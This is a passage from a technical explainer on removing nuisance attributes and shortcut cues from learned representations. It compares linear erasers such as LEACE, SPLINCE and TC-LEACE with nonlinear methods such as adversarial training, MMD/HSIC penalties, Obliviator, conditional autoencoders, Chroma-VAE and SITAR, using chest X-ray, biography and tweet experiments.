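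Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters tested this case on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies also used to test earlier erasers. The label was whether the person was a professor, and the nuisance attribute was gender. They built training sets in which the two were correlated to varying degrees and fine-tuned BERT on each. They then applied a projection to its last layer and refitted a logistic regression, tuning the penalty on validation data. In the test set, profession and gender were uncorrelated. A parallel experiment used toxic comments in English, German and French, with language as the nuisance attribute.

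They expected the largest differences where correlations are strongest and g and c are most nearly parallel, and they report that SPLINCE outperformed LEACE and SAL on the biographies. Their theorem implies that any such advantage must come from the penalty, and they verified that the methods give the same results without one. An engineer who uses LEACE could therefore try a weaker penalty before changing the projection.

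#### Frozen heads

The range can also matter when nobody refits the last layer. This mainly applies to large language models, where retraining that layer usually takes too much compute. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters applied the projections to Meta's Llama models with the last layer frozen. They report that SPLINCE removed gender stereotypes while keeping factual information that correlates with them. They give grammatical gender as an example of what such an edit should keep, because a model needs it to write correct sentences.

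For an ordinary two-class problem, the benefit may be smaller. If the frozen head is the least-squares classifier fitted to the original features, either projection reduces its output to the part of ŷ that ẑ does not explain, except that SPLINCE also multiplies this score by 1/(1 − ρ²). The ranking of patients is therefore identical. The multiplication changes decisions only if the head compares the score with a threshold away from the average or with the scores of other classes. A language model compares scores across classes whenever it chooses among thousands of possible next words. A frozen head trained another way can also respond differently to the two projections.

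Applying SPLINCE to earlier layers, or to several layers at once, caused problems in experiments, probably in part because it stretches the features. Later layers were trained on inputs within a certain range of sizes, and when ŷ and ẑ are strongly correlated, SPLINCE can move the features far outside that range. LEACE can have the same problem.

### Removing only the differences within each label

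Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which He and colleagues introduced, gives up global guardedness. It deletes the within-label part of the covariance c described earlier and leaves the other part, which comes from the association between y and z.

Let c₁ be the covariance of x with z among examples with a positive label, and c₀ the same among examples with a negative label. The formula is LEACE's with a different projection in the middle:

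r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − μ),

where Π is now the perpendicular projection onto the directions Wc₀ and Wc₁. The eraser therefore deletes at most two dimensions. On the data used to fit it, every linear score then has the same average with and without the drain among patients with a collapsed lung, and likewise among patients without one.

TC-LEACE needs no new software because it is ordinary LEACE applied to an attribute with two numerical entries, one for each label. For an example with label y and nuisance attribute z, the entry for y is z minus the average z among examples with label y, and the other entry is zero. The covariances of x with these entries are proportional to c₁ and c₀, so TC-LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change of any linear method that removes both.

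Fitting the matrix requires the target label y and the shortcut cue z for each example, but it can then be applied to new X-rays without either. An earlier approach fitted one LEACE projection for each class and used a predicted label to choose between them, so a wrong prediction would select the wrong projection.

In the two-feature example, c₀ and c₁ are both (0, 0.36), so the kernel is the vertical axis and the only surviving score is x1. LEACE's least-change rule replaces x2 with the best guess from x1, which is 0.64x1, rather than with zero. The mean squared change is 0.74, less than half that of global LEACE. A frozen head works as well as a refitted one because both coordinates are now multiples of x1.

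| Removal method | Aligned groups | Conflicting groups | Average, 90% agreement | Decorrelated test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 89.9% | 98.5% | 94.7% |
| LEACE or SPLINCE | 62.3% | 99.8% | 66.0% | 81.0% |
| TC-LEACE or JSE | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Unlike JSE, TC-LEACE does not need the features to be perpendicular. If the first coordinate were x1 + 0.5x2, the within-label covariance would point along (0.5, 1), which is the direction the drain moves the features. Deleting that direction would again leave x1.

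The features still correlate with z afterward, and a probe can guess z from x1 alone 88% of the time. He and colleagues show that the remaining covariance with z is always the covariance with y multiplied by a constant, the difference in how common the drain is between the two labels. Full within-label independence would leave the same amount, so the remaining covariance does not mean the removal failed. The method is unsuitable for engineers who need global invariance, for instance because the features cause the label.

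An engineer can also compute LEACE on data reweighted so that y and z are independent. Then c is an average of the within-label differences between the two groups of z. In the example, this again deletes only x2. The weighted version removes one direction instead of two, so it guards z within each label only if the drain shifts the features in the same direction for both labels.

### What happened on the chest X-rays

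He and colleagues compared the erasers on the 19,237 Dunedin X-rays, with pneumothorax as y and a chest tube as z. The features were 768 numbers per image from RAD-DINO, a network trained on other collections of chest X-rays. They fitted each eraser on one set of patients, trained new pneumothorax classifiers on the edited features, and measured AUROC on patients not used to fit the erasers or train the classifiers.

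| Classifier and comparison | Original features | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all X-rays | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Linear, pneumothorax with a tube against neither | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Linear, pneumothorax without a tube against neither | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Small neural network, all X-rays | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

TC-LEACE avoided 76% of the loss that LEACE caused for the linear classifier. It avoided about three quarters of the loss with two other image networks, one trained on biomedical images and text and the other on general photographs.

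In the comparison with "neither", a pneumothorax with a tube was easier to recognize than one without on the original features, as expected if the classifier relied on the tube. LEACE reversed the order, making pneumothoraces with a tube much harder to recognize than those without. TC-LEACE kept the original order but reduced the gap from 0.063 to 0.033. This matches the two-feature example, except that within-label removal closes the gap completely there.

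The shortcut does not fully explain TC-LEACE's advantage over LEACE. TC-LEACE still scored 0.046 higher in the third row, which contains no images with a tube, so the tube could not have helped. Part of the advantage elsewhere could come from the shortcut, because the test patients had the same correlation as the training patients.

In the same row, however, the linear classifier separated untreated patients, the ones the shortcut endangers, from healthy patients better on the original features than after either kind of erasure. TC-LEACE must therefore have deleted some evidence about the lung. This may be because doctors tend to drain larger collapses, so the within-label difference between patients with and without a tube includes the size of the collapse, or because of estimation error. The comparison leaves out the rare images with a tube and no pneumothorax, where removing the shortcut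 should help most, so it does not measure the method's full effect on a decorrelated population.

Estimation error is a serious concern because one of the two deleted directions depends on only about 100 X-rays in each fitting set, those with a tube but no pneumothorax. With 768 whitened features, the expected squared error of that difference of means is roughly 8 by the formula given earlier, compared with about 1 for the difference LEACE uses. He and colleagues advise collecting enough examples of every combination before choosing the conditional method.

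As on CelebA, neither eraser reduced the small neural network's performance much. Nonlinear probes could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

### Where the advantage disappears

The association between tube and label is unusually strong in the Dunedin data, where the label rates of images with and without a tube differ by 0.77. He and colleagues used the 85 pairs of CelebA attributes to study weaker associations. They measured the loss on cross-group pairs, where global erasure causes most of its damage.

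| Difference in label rates between the z groups | Change in cross-group loss when TC-LEACE replaces LEACE |
|---|---|
| Above 0.11 (average 0.23) | −0.020 to −0.022 |
| 0.026 to 0.11 (average 0.06) | About zero |
| Below 0.026 (average 0.01) | +0.0003 to +0.0009 |

Each row covers about a third of the pairs, and the ranges cover four image networks. TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss in the most strongly associated third of pairs, but was very slightly worse than LEACE in the weakest third. When y and z are nearly independent, the part of c that comes from the label is close to zero, so there is little to protect. TC-LEACE also deletes up to two directions, while LEACE deletes one.

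Across all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant in the test He and colleagues had planned in advance, after they corrected for multiple tests. This fits the explanation above, since most of the pairs had weak associations. However, the evidence for a benefit on CelebA comes from a breakdown that the planned test did not cover.

Even when the association is weak, LEACE does not guard z within labels if the drain shifts the features in different directions for sick and healthy patients. An engineer who needs the within-label guarantee should still use TC-LEACE, despite the small extra loss.

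### Which projection to use

The choice depends first on the kind of independence the task requires, then on the strength of the association and what will happen to the head. JSE and TC-LEACE have the same aim, but neither paper compares them. TC-LEACE is the safer default because its guarantee holds on the data used to fit it and it works at any angle between the features.

| Goal | Association between y and z | Head | Projection |
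|---|---|---|---|
| Global guardedness | Any | Refitted without a penalty | LEACE or mean projection; SPLINCE gives the same predictions |
| Global guardedness | Strong | Refitted with a penalty | SPLINCE, or LEACE with a weaker penalty |
| Global guardedness | Any, unless g and c are nearly parallel | Frozen last layer | Compare SPLINCE and LEACE on held-out data |
| Global guardedness | Any | Frozen network above an earlier layer | LEACE |
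| Within-label guardedness | Any | Frozen or refitted | TC-LEACE, with enough examples of every combination |
| Less reliance on z, with no guarantee | Label rates differ by more than about 0.1 | Refitted | TC-LEACE, or JSE if the features for y and z are probably perpendicular |
| Less reliance on z, with no guarantee | Label rates differ by less than about 0.1 | Refitted | LEACE |

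## Removing what a nonlinear classifier could still find

Linear erasure gives patients with and without a drain the same average features, but the distributions of those features can still differ. In the two-feature example, the score left after erasure is x1 − 0.8x2. With a drain, 90% of the scores centre on 0.2 and 10% on −1.8. Without one, 90% centre on −0.2 and 10% on 1.8. A probe that predicts "drain" when the score is slightly positive or strongly negative is right 61% of the time. If the noise in each feature had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.5, such a probe would be right 95% of the time, even though the score is linearly guarded.

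To keep every possible probe from recovering information about z, x must be statistically independent of z. Most methods that attempt this require global invariance, so the lower bounds on lost accuracy apply to them in full.

### Training against an adversary

Xie and colleagues train three networks together. An encoder E computes x from the input, a predictor M estimates y from x, and an adversary D estimates z from x. The objective is

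min over E and M, max over D, of the average of γ log D(z | x) − log M(y | x),

where D(z | x) and M(y | x) are the probabilities that the two networks give to the true values. The adversary's training raises the first term, the predictor's training lowers the second, and the encoder's training lowers both. The number γ sets how much hiding z counts.

Xie and colleagues optimize all three networks at once with a gradient reversal layer, which sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes x forward unchanged. When the training signal comes back from the adversary, the layer multiplies it by a negative number, so the change that would have helped the adversary now hurts it. Each training step has three parts:

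1. Compute x, the prediction of y and the guess of z.
2. Adjust the predictor to reduce its error on y, and the adversary to reduce its error on z.
3. Adjust the encoder to reduce the predictor's error and increase the adversary's.

Their encoder also receives z as an input. If z indicates that a photograph is dark, for example, the encoder can learn to compensate for the lighting. But the finished classifier then needs z for every new case.

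### What the game settles on

Suppose the adversary and the predictor are always the best possible for the current encoder. Their outputs are then the true probabilities of z and y given x, and the encoder's task reduces to minimizing

H(y | x) − γH(z | x),

the uncertainty left about y minus γ times the uncertainty left about z. As noted earlier, the two aims conflict only if y and z are associated, and γ then decides the outcome.

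The two-feature example with the noise removed shows how. The table compares three representations, with uncertainty in bits.

| Representation | Uncertainty about y | Uncertainty about z | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both y and z | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y alone | 0 | 0.47 | −0.47γ |
| Best globally invariant one | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 − γ |

Keeping y alone beats keeping both for any positive γ, and complete removal beats keeping y alone once γ exceeds about 1.5. The weight therefore affects the kind of invariance as well as the strength of the removal. A small γ favours a representation that satisfies within-label invariance, while a large one favours global invariance, which removes most of the information about the diagnosis. An engineer who wants within-label invariance can train for it directly by giving the adversary y as well as x. The encoder's objective then improves only when it removes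 information in x about z that y doesn't already provide.

Xie and colleagues set γ to 1 for their tests on credit and income records. On the credit data, with gender as z, their classifier's accuracy was 0.744, compared with 0.727 and 0.723 for two earlier methods. On the income data, with age as z, its accuracy was 0.844, compared with 0.813 and 0.823. A logistic regression trained on the new features predicted z no better than always guessing the more common value. But logistic regression is a linear classifier, so this check could not detect information about z in nonlinear form.

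### Why beating the adversary is not enough

For a stricter check, Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained an encoder on tweets against an adversary, froze the encoder, and then trained a new network, the attacker, to predict z from the frozen features. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same data. The label y was either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, and z was the author's dialect (a proxy for race), gender or age. They balanced the data so that random guessing would be right half the time.

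In the experiment on sentiment and dialect, the adversary's accuracy stayed near 50% throughout training and was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. The attacker reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

| Label and attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | Attacker's accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, dialect | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, dialect | 71.5% | 63.1% |
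| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed over half of the excess over guessing in the first row and very little of it for gender and age.

The theory requires the best possible adversary at every step. In practice, the features change while the adversary is learning, so the encoder only has to defeat the adversary's current weights. An attacker trained on frozen features can find what the adversary missed. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out another explanation, that the encoder had removed z from the features of the training tweets but not from those of new ones. Attackers trained on 90% of the training tweets still predicted z for the other 10% with 58% to 64% accuracy. The tweets whose dialect the attackers consistently predicted correctly contained rarer words, which the adversary may have seen too few times to learn from.

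Stronger adversaries helped only partly. Elazar and Goldberg tried hidden layers of up to 8,000 units, larger weights on the adversary, and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy on dialect to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn sentiment at all. When they correlated dialect with sentiment, using an 80:20 split, larger adversaries left more information about dialect than the standard one. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy to 58.6% in this setting, but sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5% to 71.5%.

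### Penalties that need no adversary

An alternative is to add a penalty that measures the dependence between x and z directly. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) proposed one based on information theory in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*. Let v be the input. Since x depends on z only through v,

I(x; z) = I(x; v) − I(x; v | z) = I(x; v) − H(v | z) + H(v | x, z).

Nobody can compute the last term exactly, but the loss of a decoder that reconstructs v from x and z is an upper bound on it. H(v | z) depends only on the data, so training doesn't change it. To reduce the bound, we therefore train the encoder to keep little information about the input overall, and the decoder to reconstruct the input from x and z. Because the decoder receives z separately, any part of x that repeats z adds to the first term without reducing the last. The bound is loose if the decoder is poor,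 which is a concern for detailed images.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Veitch and colleagues used as a penalty, compares the distribution of x in two groups. It requires a kernel k(a, b), a function that scores the similarity of two points. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−|a − b|²/2σ²), where σ sets the distance over which points count as similar. Then

MMD² = average k within group 1 + average k within group 0 − 2 × average k between the groups.

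The within-group averages use pairs of different examples. If the groups have the same distribution, a pair from different groups is as similar on average as a pair from the same group, so the total is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the total is zero only if the distributions are the same.

In the earlier example, a linearly guarded feature is 0 in one group and +1 or −1 with equal probability in the other. With σ = 1, MMD² is 1 + 0.57 − 1.21 = 0.35. With σ = 10, it is 0.00007, which would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. In practice, the guarantee that MMD detects every difference therefore depends on a suitable σ, and some methods sum several kernels of different widths.

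The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) handles attributes with many values, including continuous ones such as a patient's age. It starts from the fact that x and z are independent exactly when no function of x has a nonzero covariance with any function of z. HSIC restricts the search to the functions that two kernels can express, finds the pairs that covary most, and adds up their squared covariances. From n examples, *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* estimates it as

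HSIC ≈ (1/n²) trace(KHLH).

Each entry of K is the similarity between two examples' representations, and each entry of L is the similarity between their values of z. The matrix H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ subtracts the averages from the rows and columns. The estimate is large when examples with similar representations also tend to have similar values of z.

HSIC connects the linear and nonlinear methods. If both kernels are ordinary dot products, it equals the squared length of Cov(x, z), which LEACE sets to zero. If z is 0 or 1, and x has a Gaussian kernel while z keeps the dot product, HSIC equals p²(1 − p)² times MMD², where p is the share of examples with z = 1. For a drain recorded as present or absent, the HSIC and MMD² penalties therefore differ only in weight.

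Language-model developers face a similar problem with reward models, which score a chatbot's answers to steer its training. People often prefer longer answers, so a reward model can learn to reward length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (*Beyond Reward Hacking*, 2025) treat length as the nuisance attribute. They divide answers into bins by length and add an MMD penalty on differences between the bins. They report that the penalty reduces reliance on length and on other spurious cues, such as agreement with the user. However, length poses the same dilemma as the drain, because some questions need long answers. The within-label version of the penalty would compare bins separately among preferred and rejected answers.

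### Matching densities with a projection

An engineer can also apply such a penalty to the features of a network that is already trained. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this with LEOPARD, an orthogonal projection that keeps r dimensions. LEOPARD chooses these dimensions so that the distributions of the projected features match across the values of z.

They write the projection as P = UUᵀ, where U has r columns, and minimize

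γ|UᵀU − I|² + MMD²

by gradient descent. The first term keeps the columns of U close to perpendicular and of unit length. After training, they replace UUᵀ with the nearest exact projection. A second version applies a perpendicular form of LEACE first and then searches the remaining dimensions. It erased more at the same r, because the MMD penalty on its own was poor at removing strong differences in the averages.

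Saillenfest and Lemberger tested LEOPARD on the Bias in Bios biographies, using 768-dimensional BERT features. Before erasure, nonlinear classifiers predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy and profession with 80.0%. When the two-step version kept 150 dimensions, accuracy fell to 55.9% for gender and 65.5% for profession. When it kept 50, both fell to 54.1%. Always guessing the more common gender would score 53.5%. LEOPARD deleted more than 600 dimensions to bring nonlinear classifiers near that baseline, while LEACE deletes one for the same attribute.

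They chose orthogonal projections to preserve distances, but a projection preserves the distance between two points only if the points differ solely in the dimensions it keeps. On word vectors, they measured how many of each word's neighbours stayed neighbours after erasure. The score was 0.76, where 1 means no change and 0.5 is chance level.

Sometimes no projection can make the representation fully independent of the shortcut cue and still keep the target label. In the two-feature example, linear erasure leaves only one score, and full independence would require deleting that score and all the information it carries about the diagnosis. LEOPARD also did worse on tweets than two earlier nonlinear erasers, which Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute to the limits of a linear map.

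Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti point out that transforming the features with a kernel and then erasing z linearly protects only against classifiers that are linear in the transformed features. A classifier that is nonlinear in them may still find z.

### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues instead train a nonlinear map from x to an edited representation x′. Their method, Obliviator, alternates between two steps.

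- **Train an encoder.** A small neural network computes x′ from the current features. Its training minimizes HSIC(x′, z) and, with chosen weights, maximizes the HSIC of x′ with the original features, with the current features and, if labels are available, with y.
- **Rearrange the result.** An eigenvalue problem finds the functions of x′ that covary most with the same quantities, among those with zero covariance with every function of z that its kernel can express. Their values become the input to the next encoder.

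The second step strengthens useful signals that the encoder might otherwise lose as it removes z. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder without this step, accuracy on gender fell at first and then levelled off above chance.

One of their failed attempts, like adversarial training, made gender harder to learn without removing it. A four-layer encoder without the second step reduced neural-network probes for gender to chance, but a support vector machine, another nonlinear classifier, was still right about 80% of the time. After the rearranging step had reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine.

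Because the process is gradual, Akbari and colleagues can measure accuracy on y and z after every round and plot one against the other. On the biographies, Obliviator reduced the accuracy of gender probes to about chance, and it kept more accuracy on profession than the earlier erasers at every level of removal. With BERT features and no profession labels, reducing accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 70% took only 22 of the 483 seconds, while going from 60% to chance took 324.

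The curves worsen as y and z become more strongly associated. Akbari and colleagues removed dialect from features of tweets until a probe predicted it correctly 55% of the time. They varied the share of positive tweets that were in African American English, with the reverse share among negative tweets.

| Share of positive tweets in the dialect | Accuracy on sentiment before erasure | Accuracy after erasure |
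|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

They blame the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of how strongly the features depend on dialect in the wider population. Part of the loss comes from requiring predictions to be independent of dialect, which limits accuracy to about 70% with the skew in the last row. The rest, at least 12 points, comes from the features, the method or the estimate.

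### The conditional autoencoder

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, by Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, replaces Obliviator's alternating steps with one objective. An encoder computes x′ from x, and a decoder d tries to rebuild x from x′ and z. Training minimizes

average |x − d(x′, z)|² + λ · HSIC(x′, z).

As in Moyer and colleagues' bound, the decoder receives z separately, so x′ only has to supply the remaining information. After training, the engineer discards the decoder and uses x′, which can be computed for new examples without z.

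The accompanying theorem assumes that x = f(u, z), where u is everything worth keeping, f never maps two different pairs to the same x, and u is independent of z. If x′ is independent of z and the decoder rebuilds x perfectly, then

I(x; x′) = H(x | z) = H(u),

and no other representation that is independent of z and computed from x can keep more information about x. The proof has three steps.

1. The encoder computes x′ from x, and x′ is independent of z, so I(x; x′) = I(x; x′ | z) = H(x | z) − H(x | x′, z).
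2. Perfect reconstruction means that x′ and z together determine x, so the last term is zero.
3. Once z is known, x and u determine each other. Since u is independent of z, H(x | z) = H(u).

Simai and colleagues state the theorem for discrete variables, and training may not reach the ideal result it describes. They also show that a small reconstruction error implies a small error in recovering u, if small changes in x never correspond to large changes in u.

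The assumption that u is independent of z fails for any shortcut. Here, the diagnosis is part of u and is correlated with the drain. Suppose, in the two-feature example, that x2 recorded the drain without noise. An encoder could then set x′ to a patient's rank on x1 among patients with the same drain status. Ranks have the same distribution in both groups, so x′ is independent of z. A decoder given the drain status can convert the rank back into x1, so reconstruction is perfect too. But patients ranked between the 10th and 90th percentiles mostly have a collapsed lung if they have a drain and mostly don't if they have none. A head given only the rank is therefore right at most 60% of the time. x′ still contains the information about the lung, but that information is of little use without z.

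Simai and colleagues criticize Obliviator for using HSIC to preserve information. HSIC works as a penalty because it is zero only under independence, but a larger value does not always mean more information. Multiplying x′ by a small constant loses no information but brings HSIC close to zero. Simai and colleagues use this to construct two cases with the same HSIC and different mutual information. Obliviator normalizes its features, which prevents this rescaling, but maximizing HSIC can still favour whatever the chosen kernel measures best.

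The results on Bias in Bios support the criticism. All the figures below use features from BERT.

| Method | Uses profession labels | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | – | 99.4% | 80% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | No | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator | No | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator | Yes | about 56% | about 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | No | about 56% | about 74% |

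The LEOPARD row comes from Saillenfest and Lemberger, who used weaker probes, so its true leakage may be higher. The other erasers were all tested the same way, with the strongest of three five-layer networks as the probe. On features from three other language models, the conditional autoencoder preserved profession accuracy about 5 to 7 points better than the best version of Obliviator at similar levels of removal.

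The method does not achieve exact independence. Simai and colleagues tested for remaining dependence between x′ and dialect on held-out tweets. With samples of 1,000 tweets, the test detected no dependence in 20 attempts. With 5,000, it detected dependence in 10 of 20 attempts on the sentiment data and 13 of 20 on the mention data.

They report that a full run on the biographies took 549 seconds, compared with 1,506 seconds for Obliviator. Akbari and colleagues' own figure for Obliviator was 483 seconds on an older graphics processor, so the speed advantage probably depends on the implementation and the number of rounds.

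### A nonlinear meaning of "orthogonal"

The methods so far edit the features. *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) instead corrects the classifier's output, aiming for within-label invariance.

For linear classifiers, "orthogonal" means that the two weight vectors are perpendicular. Xu and colleagues give a definition that doesn't involve angles and applies to variables a and b of any kind. The two are orthogonal if they are independent given y and a smooth, reversible map connects the pair to the input. In the two-feature example, x1 and x2 meet this definition because their noise is independent and x2 depends on the lung only through y. They would still meet it if a network mixed the two coordinates nonlinearly, as long as the mixing was smooth and reversible.

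Let a be the shortcut and b the rest. Because a and b are independent given y, the probability density of the input given y is the density of a times the density of b, multiplied by a factor that is the same for every label. By Bayes' rule, dividing out the contribution of a gives

p(y | b) ∝ P(y) · p(y | input) / p(y | a).

An engineer can therefore compute the ratio without finding b, using an ordinary classifier for the numerator and a classifier that uses only the shortcut for the denominator. If the shortcut is a recorded attribute z, the denominator is the share of each label among examples with that value of z.

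In the Dunedin X-rays, 88% of images with a chest tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without and 17% overall. If the ordinary classifier gives a patient with a tube a 90% probability of pneumothorax, the corrected probability is 20%, because the tube alone would put it at 88%. For a patient without a tube, a probability of 50% rises to 62%. Kina and Petersen made essentially the same adjustment for chest tubes, and both methods require knowing whether each new patient has one.

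In theory, reweighting the training data gives the same classifier as the correction. When the attribute is recorded, Xu and colleagues derive the weights P(y)/P(y | z), which are the same as those of Makar and colleagues. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, training with these weights became unstable as the association grew, while the correction stayed stable because it leaves the training unchanged.

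On the credit data, with age as z, the correction reduced the gap between groups within each label from 0.33 to 0.18 and lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 75.4%. An adversarially trained classifier had a gap of 0.17 and an accuracy of 73.0%. On the income data, with gender as z, the adversarial classifier had a smaller gap than the correction (0.07 compared with 0.12) and higher accuracy (84.0% compared with 81.6%).

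The correction cannot add evidence that the ordinary classifier ignored. Xu and colleagues warn that networks often learn only the simplest features. If a network had learned only the tube, nothing would be left after the division. The predicted probabilities also have to be accurate, since dividing by a small number magnifies any error. Like other within-label methods, the formula removes some evidence about the lung if doctors drain larger collapses more often.

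### When the extra power is worth its cost

Linear erasure is usually enough if only a linear head will use the features. It has an exact solution and needs no tuning against a probe. Nonlinear erasure becomes worthwhile when a nonlinear model will use the features, or when the engineer cannot control which model will. Linear erasure does little to stop a nonlinear model from recovering the shortcut cue, as the Dunedin X-rays showed.

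The choice of method depends as much on how strongly y and z are associated as on the type of classifier that might recover z. When the association is weak, as with most pairs of attributes in CelebA, enforcing global independence does little harm, and the conditional autoencoder is a reasonable first choice. When it is strong, a more powerful eraser can do more harm because it also removes traces of z that are present only because y predicts z. The earlier remedies, reweighting the data first or penalizing dependence within each label, then apply to both MMD and HSIC penalties.

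Both remedies require many examples of the rare combinations. Saillenfest and Lemberger used batches of at least 8,192 biographies to estimate MMD, and Simai and colleagues used 16,384 examples for HSIC. On the Dunedin X-rays, a nonlinear penalty would require estimating a whole distribution from the 170 images with a tube and no pneumothorax, while TC-LEACE needs only their average. If the tube status of new patients is known, correcting the score is more practical because it requires only the four counts and a well-calibrated classifier.

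The task may also not need complete removal. On the biographies, the conditional autoencoder kept 76% to 77% accuracy on profession with λ between 0.1 and 0.5. Raising λ to 5 lowered accuracy on gender to 54.7%, one point above guessing, but also lowered accuracy on profession to 72.3%.

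## Removing a shortcut that nobody has labelled

The erasers described so far all need some examples with a recorded value of z. Often there are none, because labelling is expensive or because nobody has noticed the shortcut. The representation x and the label y are then the only data, and they are not enough to determine which features are legitimate. In the two-feature example, x1 and x2 both predict y, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.72. Choosing which one to keep requires knowing that x1 shows the lung and x2 shows the tube.

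A method without labels for z must therefore assume something about how shortcuts differ from real features. Researchers have variously assumed that shortcuts are easier to learn, that they vary between data sources, that they show up in a model's mistakes, or that ordinary training will discard them.

### Treating the easiest cue as the shortcut

Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) assume in *Chroma-VAE* that a shortcut takes little information to encode. Their method uses a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses an image into a short code, here the representation x, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that code.

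1. Split x into a small part and a large part.
2. Train the encoder, the decoder and a classifier together. The decoder receives all of x, but the classifier receives only the small part.
3. Discard this classifier, freeze the encoder, and train a new classifier on the large part.

In step 2, the classifier's errors change the encoder only through the small part, so that part comes to hold whatever information predicts the label most compactly. The rest of the image information that the decoder needs goes into the large part.

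Yang and colleagues tested this on ColoredMNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits. The label is whether the digit is below five, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that read every digit correctly would score 75%. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of the training images and only 10% of the test images. A standard classifier scored 17.8% on the test images. The classifier trained on the large part scored 72.4%, while the discarded classifier, trained on the small part, scored 14.5%, as expected if the small part held the colour.

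They also checked the split by eye, by replacing one part of the code with random noise and decoding the result. When they kept only the small part, the rebuilt digits had the right colour but varying shapes, and when they kept only the large part, the reverse happened. An engineer can use such pictures to choose the size of the small part, but has to be able to recognize the shortcut on sight.

The method is less convincing on chest X-rays. Yang and colleagues combined images from two hospital collections so that 90% of the images from one showed pneumonia and 90% of those from the other did not. Worst-group accuracy rose from 10.3% to 57.8%, but average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%. They suspect that the VAE models X-rays poorly and loses details that matter for the diagnosis.

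The large part may also still contain the shortcut. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) reports that Chroma-VAE lost most of its robustness when the final classifier was logistic regression or a small neural network. Yang and colleagues got their best result on the digits with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares distances. According to Pal and colleagues, the encoder only shrinks the shortcut in the large part. A shrunken feature hardly affects distances, but a classifier with trained weights can scale it back up.

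### Leaving the shortcut in and reducing sensitivity to it

Pal and colleagues' own method, SITAR, leaves the shortcut in the representation and trains the classifier not to respond to it. It also uses a VAE, with an extra penalty that encourages each coordinate of x to represent a separate property of the image. SITAR treats the coordinates that correlate most strongly with the label as probable shortcuts. It computes

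vⱼ = |correlation of xⱼ with y|

and adds noise to each coordinate in proportion:

x̄ⱼ = xⱼ + α vⱼ eⱼ,

where eⱼ is standard normal noise and α sets the overall strength. The classifier f and the VAE then train together to minimize

VAE loss + loss(f(x̄), y) + λ|f(x) − f(x̄)|².

The middle term asks for correct predictions despite the noise. The last one asks for the same output with and without it.

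For small α, the noise acts as a penalty on sensitivity. Its average is zero, so its first-order effects cancel and only terms proportional to its variance remain. With λ = 1, the last two terms come to approximately

loss(f(x), y) + α² Σⱼ vⱼ² (Sⱼ + Cⱼ).

Here Sⱼ is a weighted square of how fast the classifier's outputs change with xⱼ. Cⱼ measures how sharply the outputs curve along xⱼ and is zero for a linear classifier. A coordinate with twice the correlation gets four times the penalty.

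On ColoredMNIST, SITAR's accuracy hardly depended on the strength of the shortcut. The table gives accuracy on test images with the correlation reversed.

| Training images where colour matches the label | Standard training | SITAR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| 70% | 66.7% | 70.2% |
| 90% | 27.3% | 71.5% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 70.3% |

In the first row, where there is no shortcut to remove, the method loses about four points. Reweighting cannot handle the setting in the last row, because the training data contain no conflicting examples. Pal and colleagues also tried this setting on photographs and got the following worst-group accuracies.

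| Label and shortcut | Standard training | Chroma-VAE | SITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, gender | 27.5% | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| Attractiveness, smiling | 15.3% | 53.1% | 61.0% |
| Bird type, background | 23.9% | 11.2% | 31.0% |

None of the methods worked on the bird images, where guessing would score 50%. A background fills much of the image and takes a lot of information to encode, and Yang and colleagues had anticipated this limitation. When Pal and colleagues started from a pretrained network and restored the conflicting examples, SITAR reached 87.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 72.6% for standard training. But they selected those models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires background labels. On tumour slides from hospitals absent from the training data, SITAR scored 83.3% and standard training 81.6%, a difference smaller than SITAR's standard deviation between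 runs.

SITAR also depends on the VAE putting the shortcut in its own coordinate. When Pal and colleagues weakened the penalty that separates the coordinates, accuracy on the reversed digits fell to about 10%. Yang and colleagues, however, found that strengthening the same penalty made Chroma-VAE worse. They suggest that the penalty cannot separate colour from digit shape when both correlate with the label, and hence with each other.

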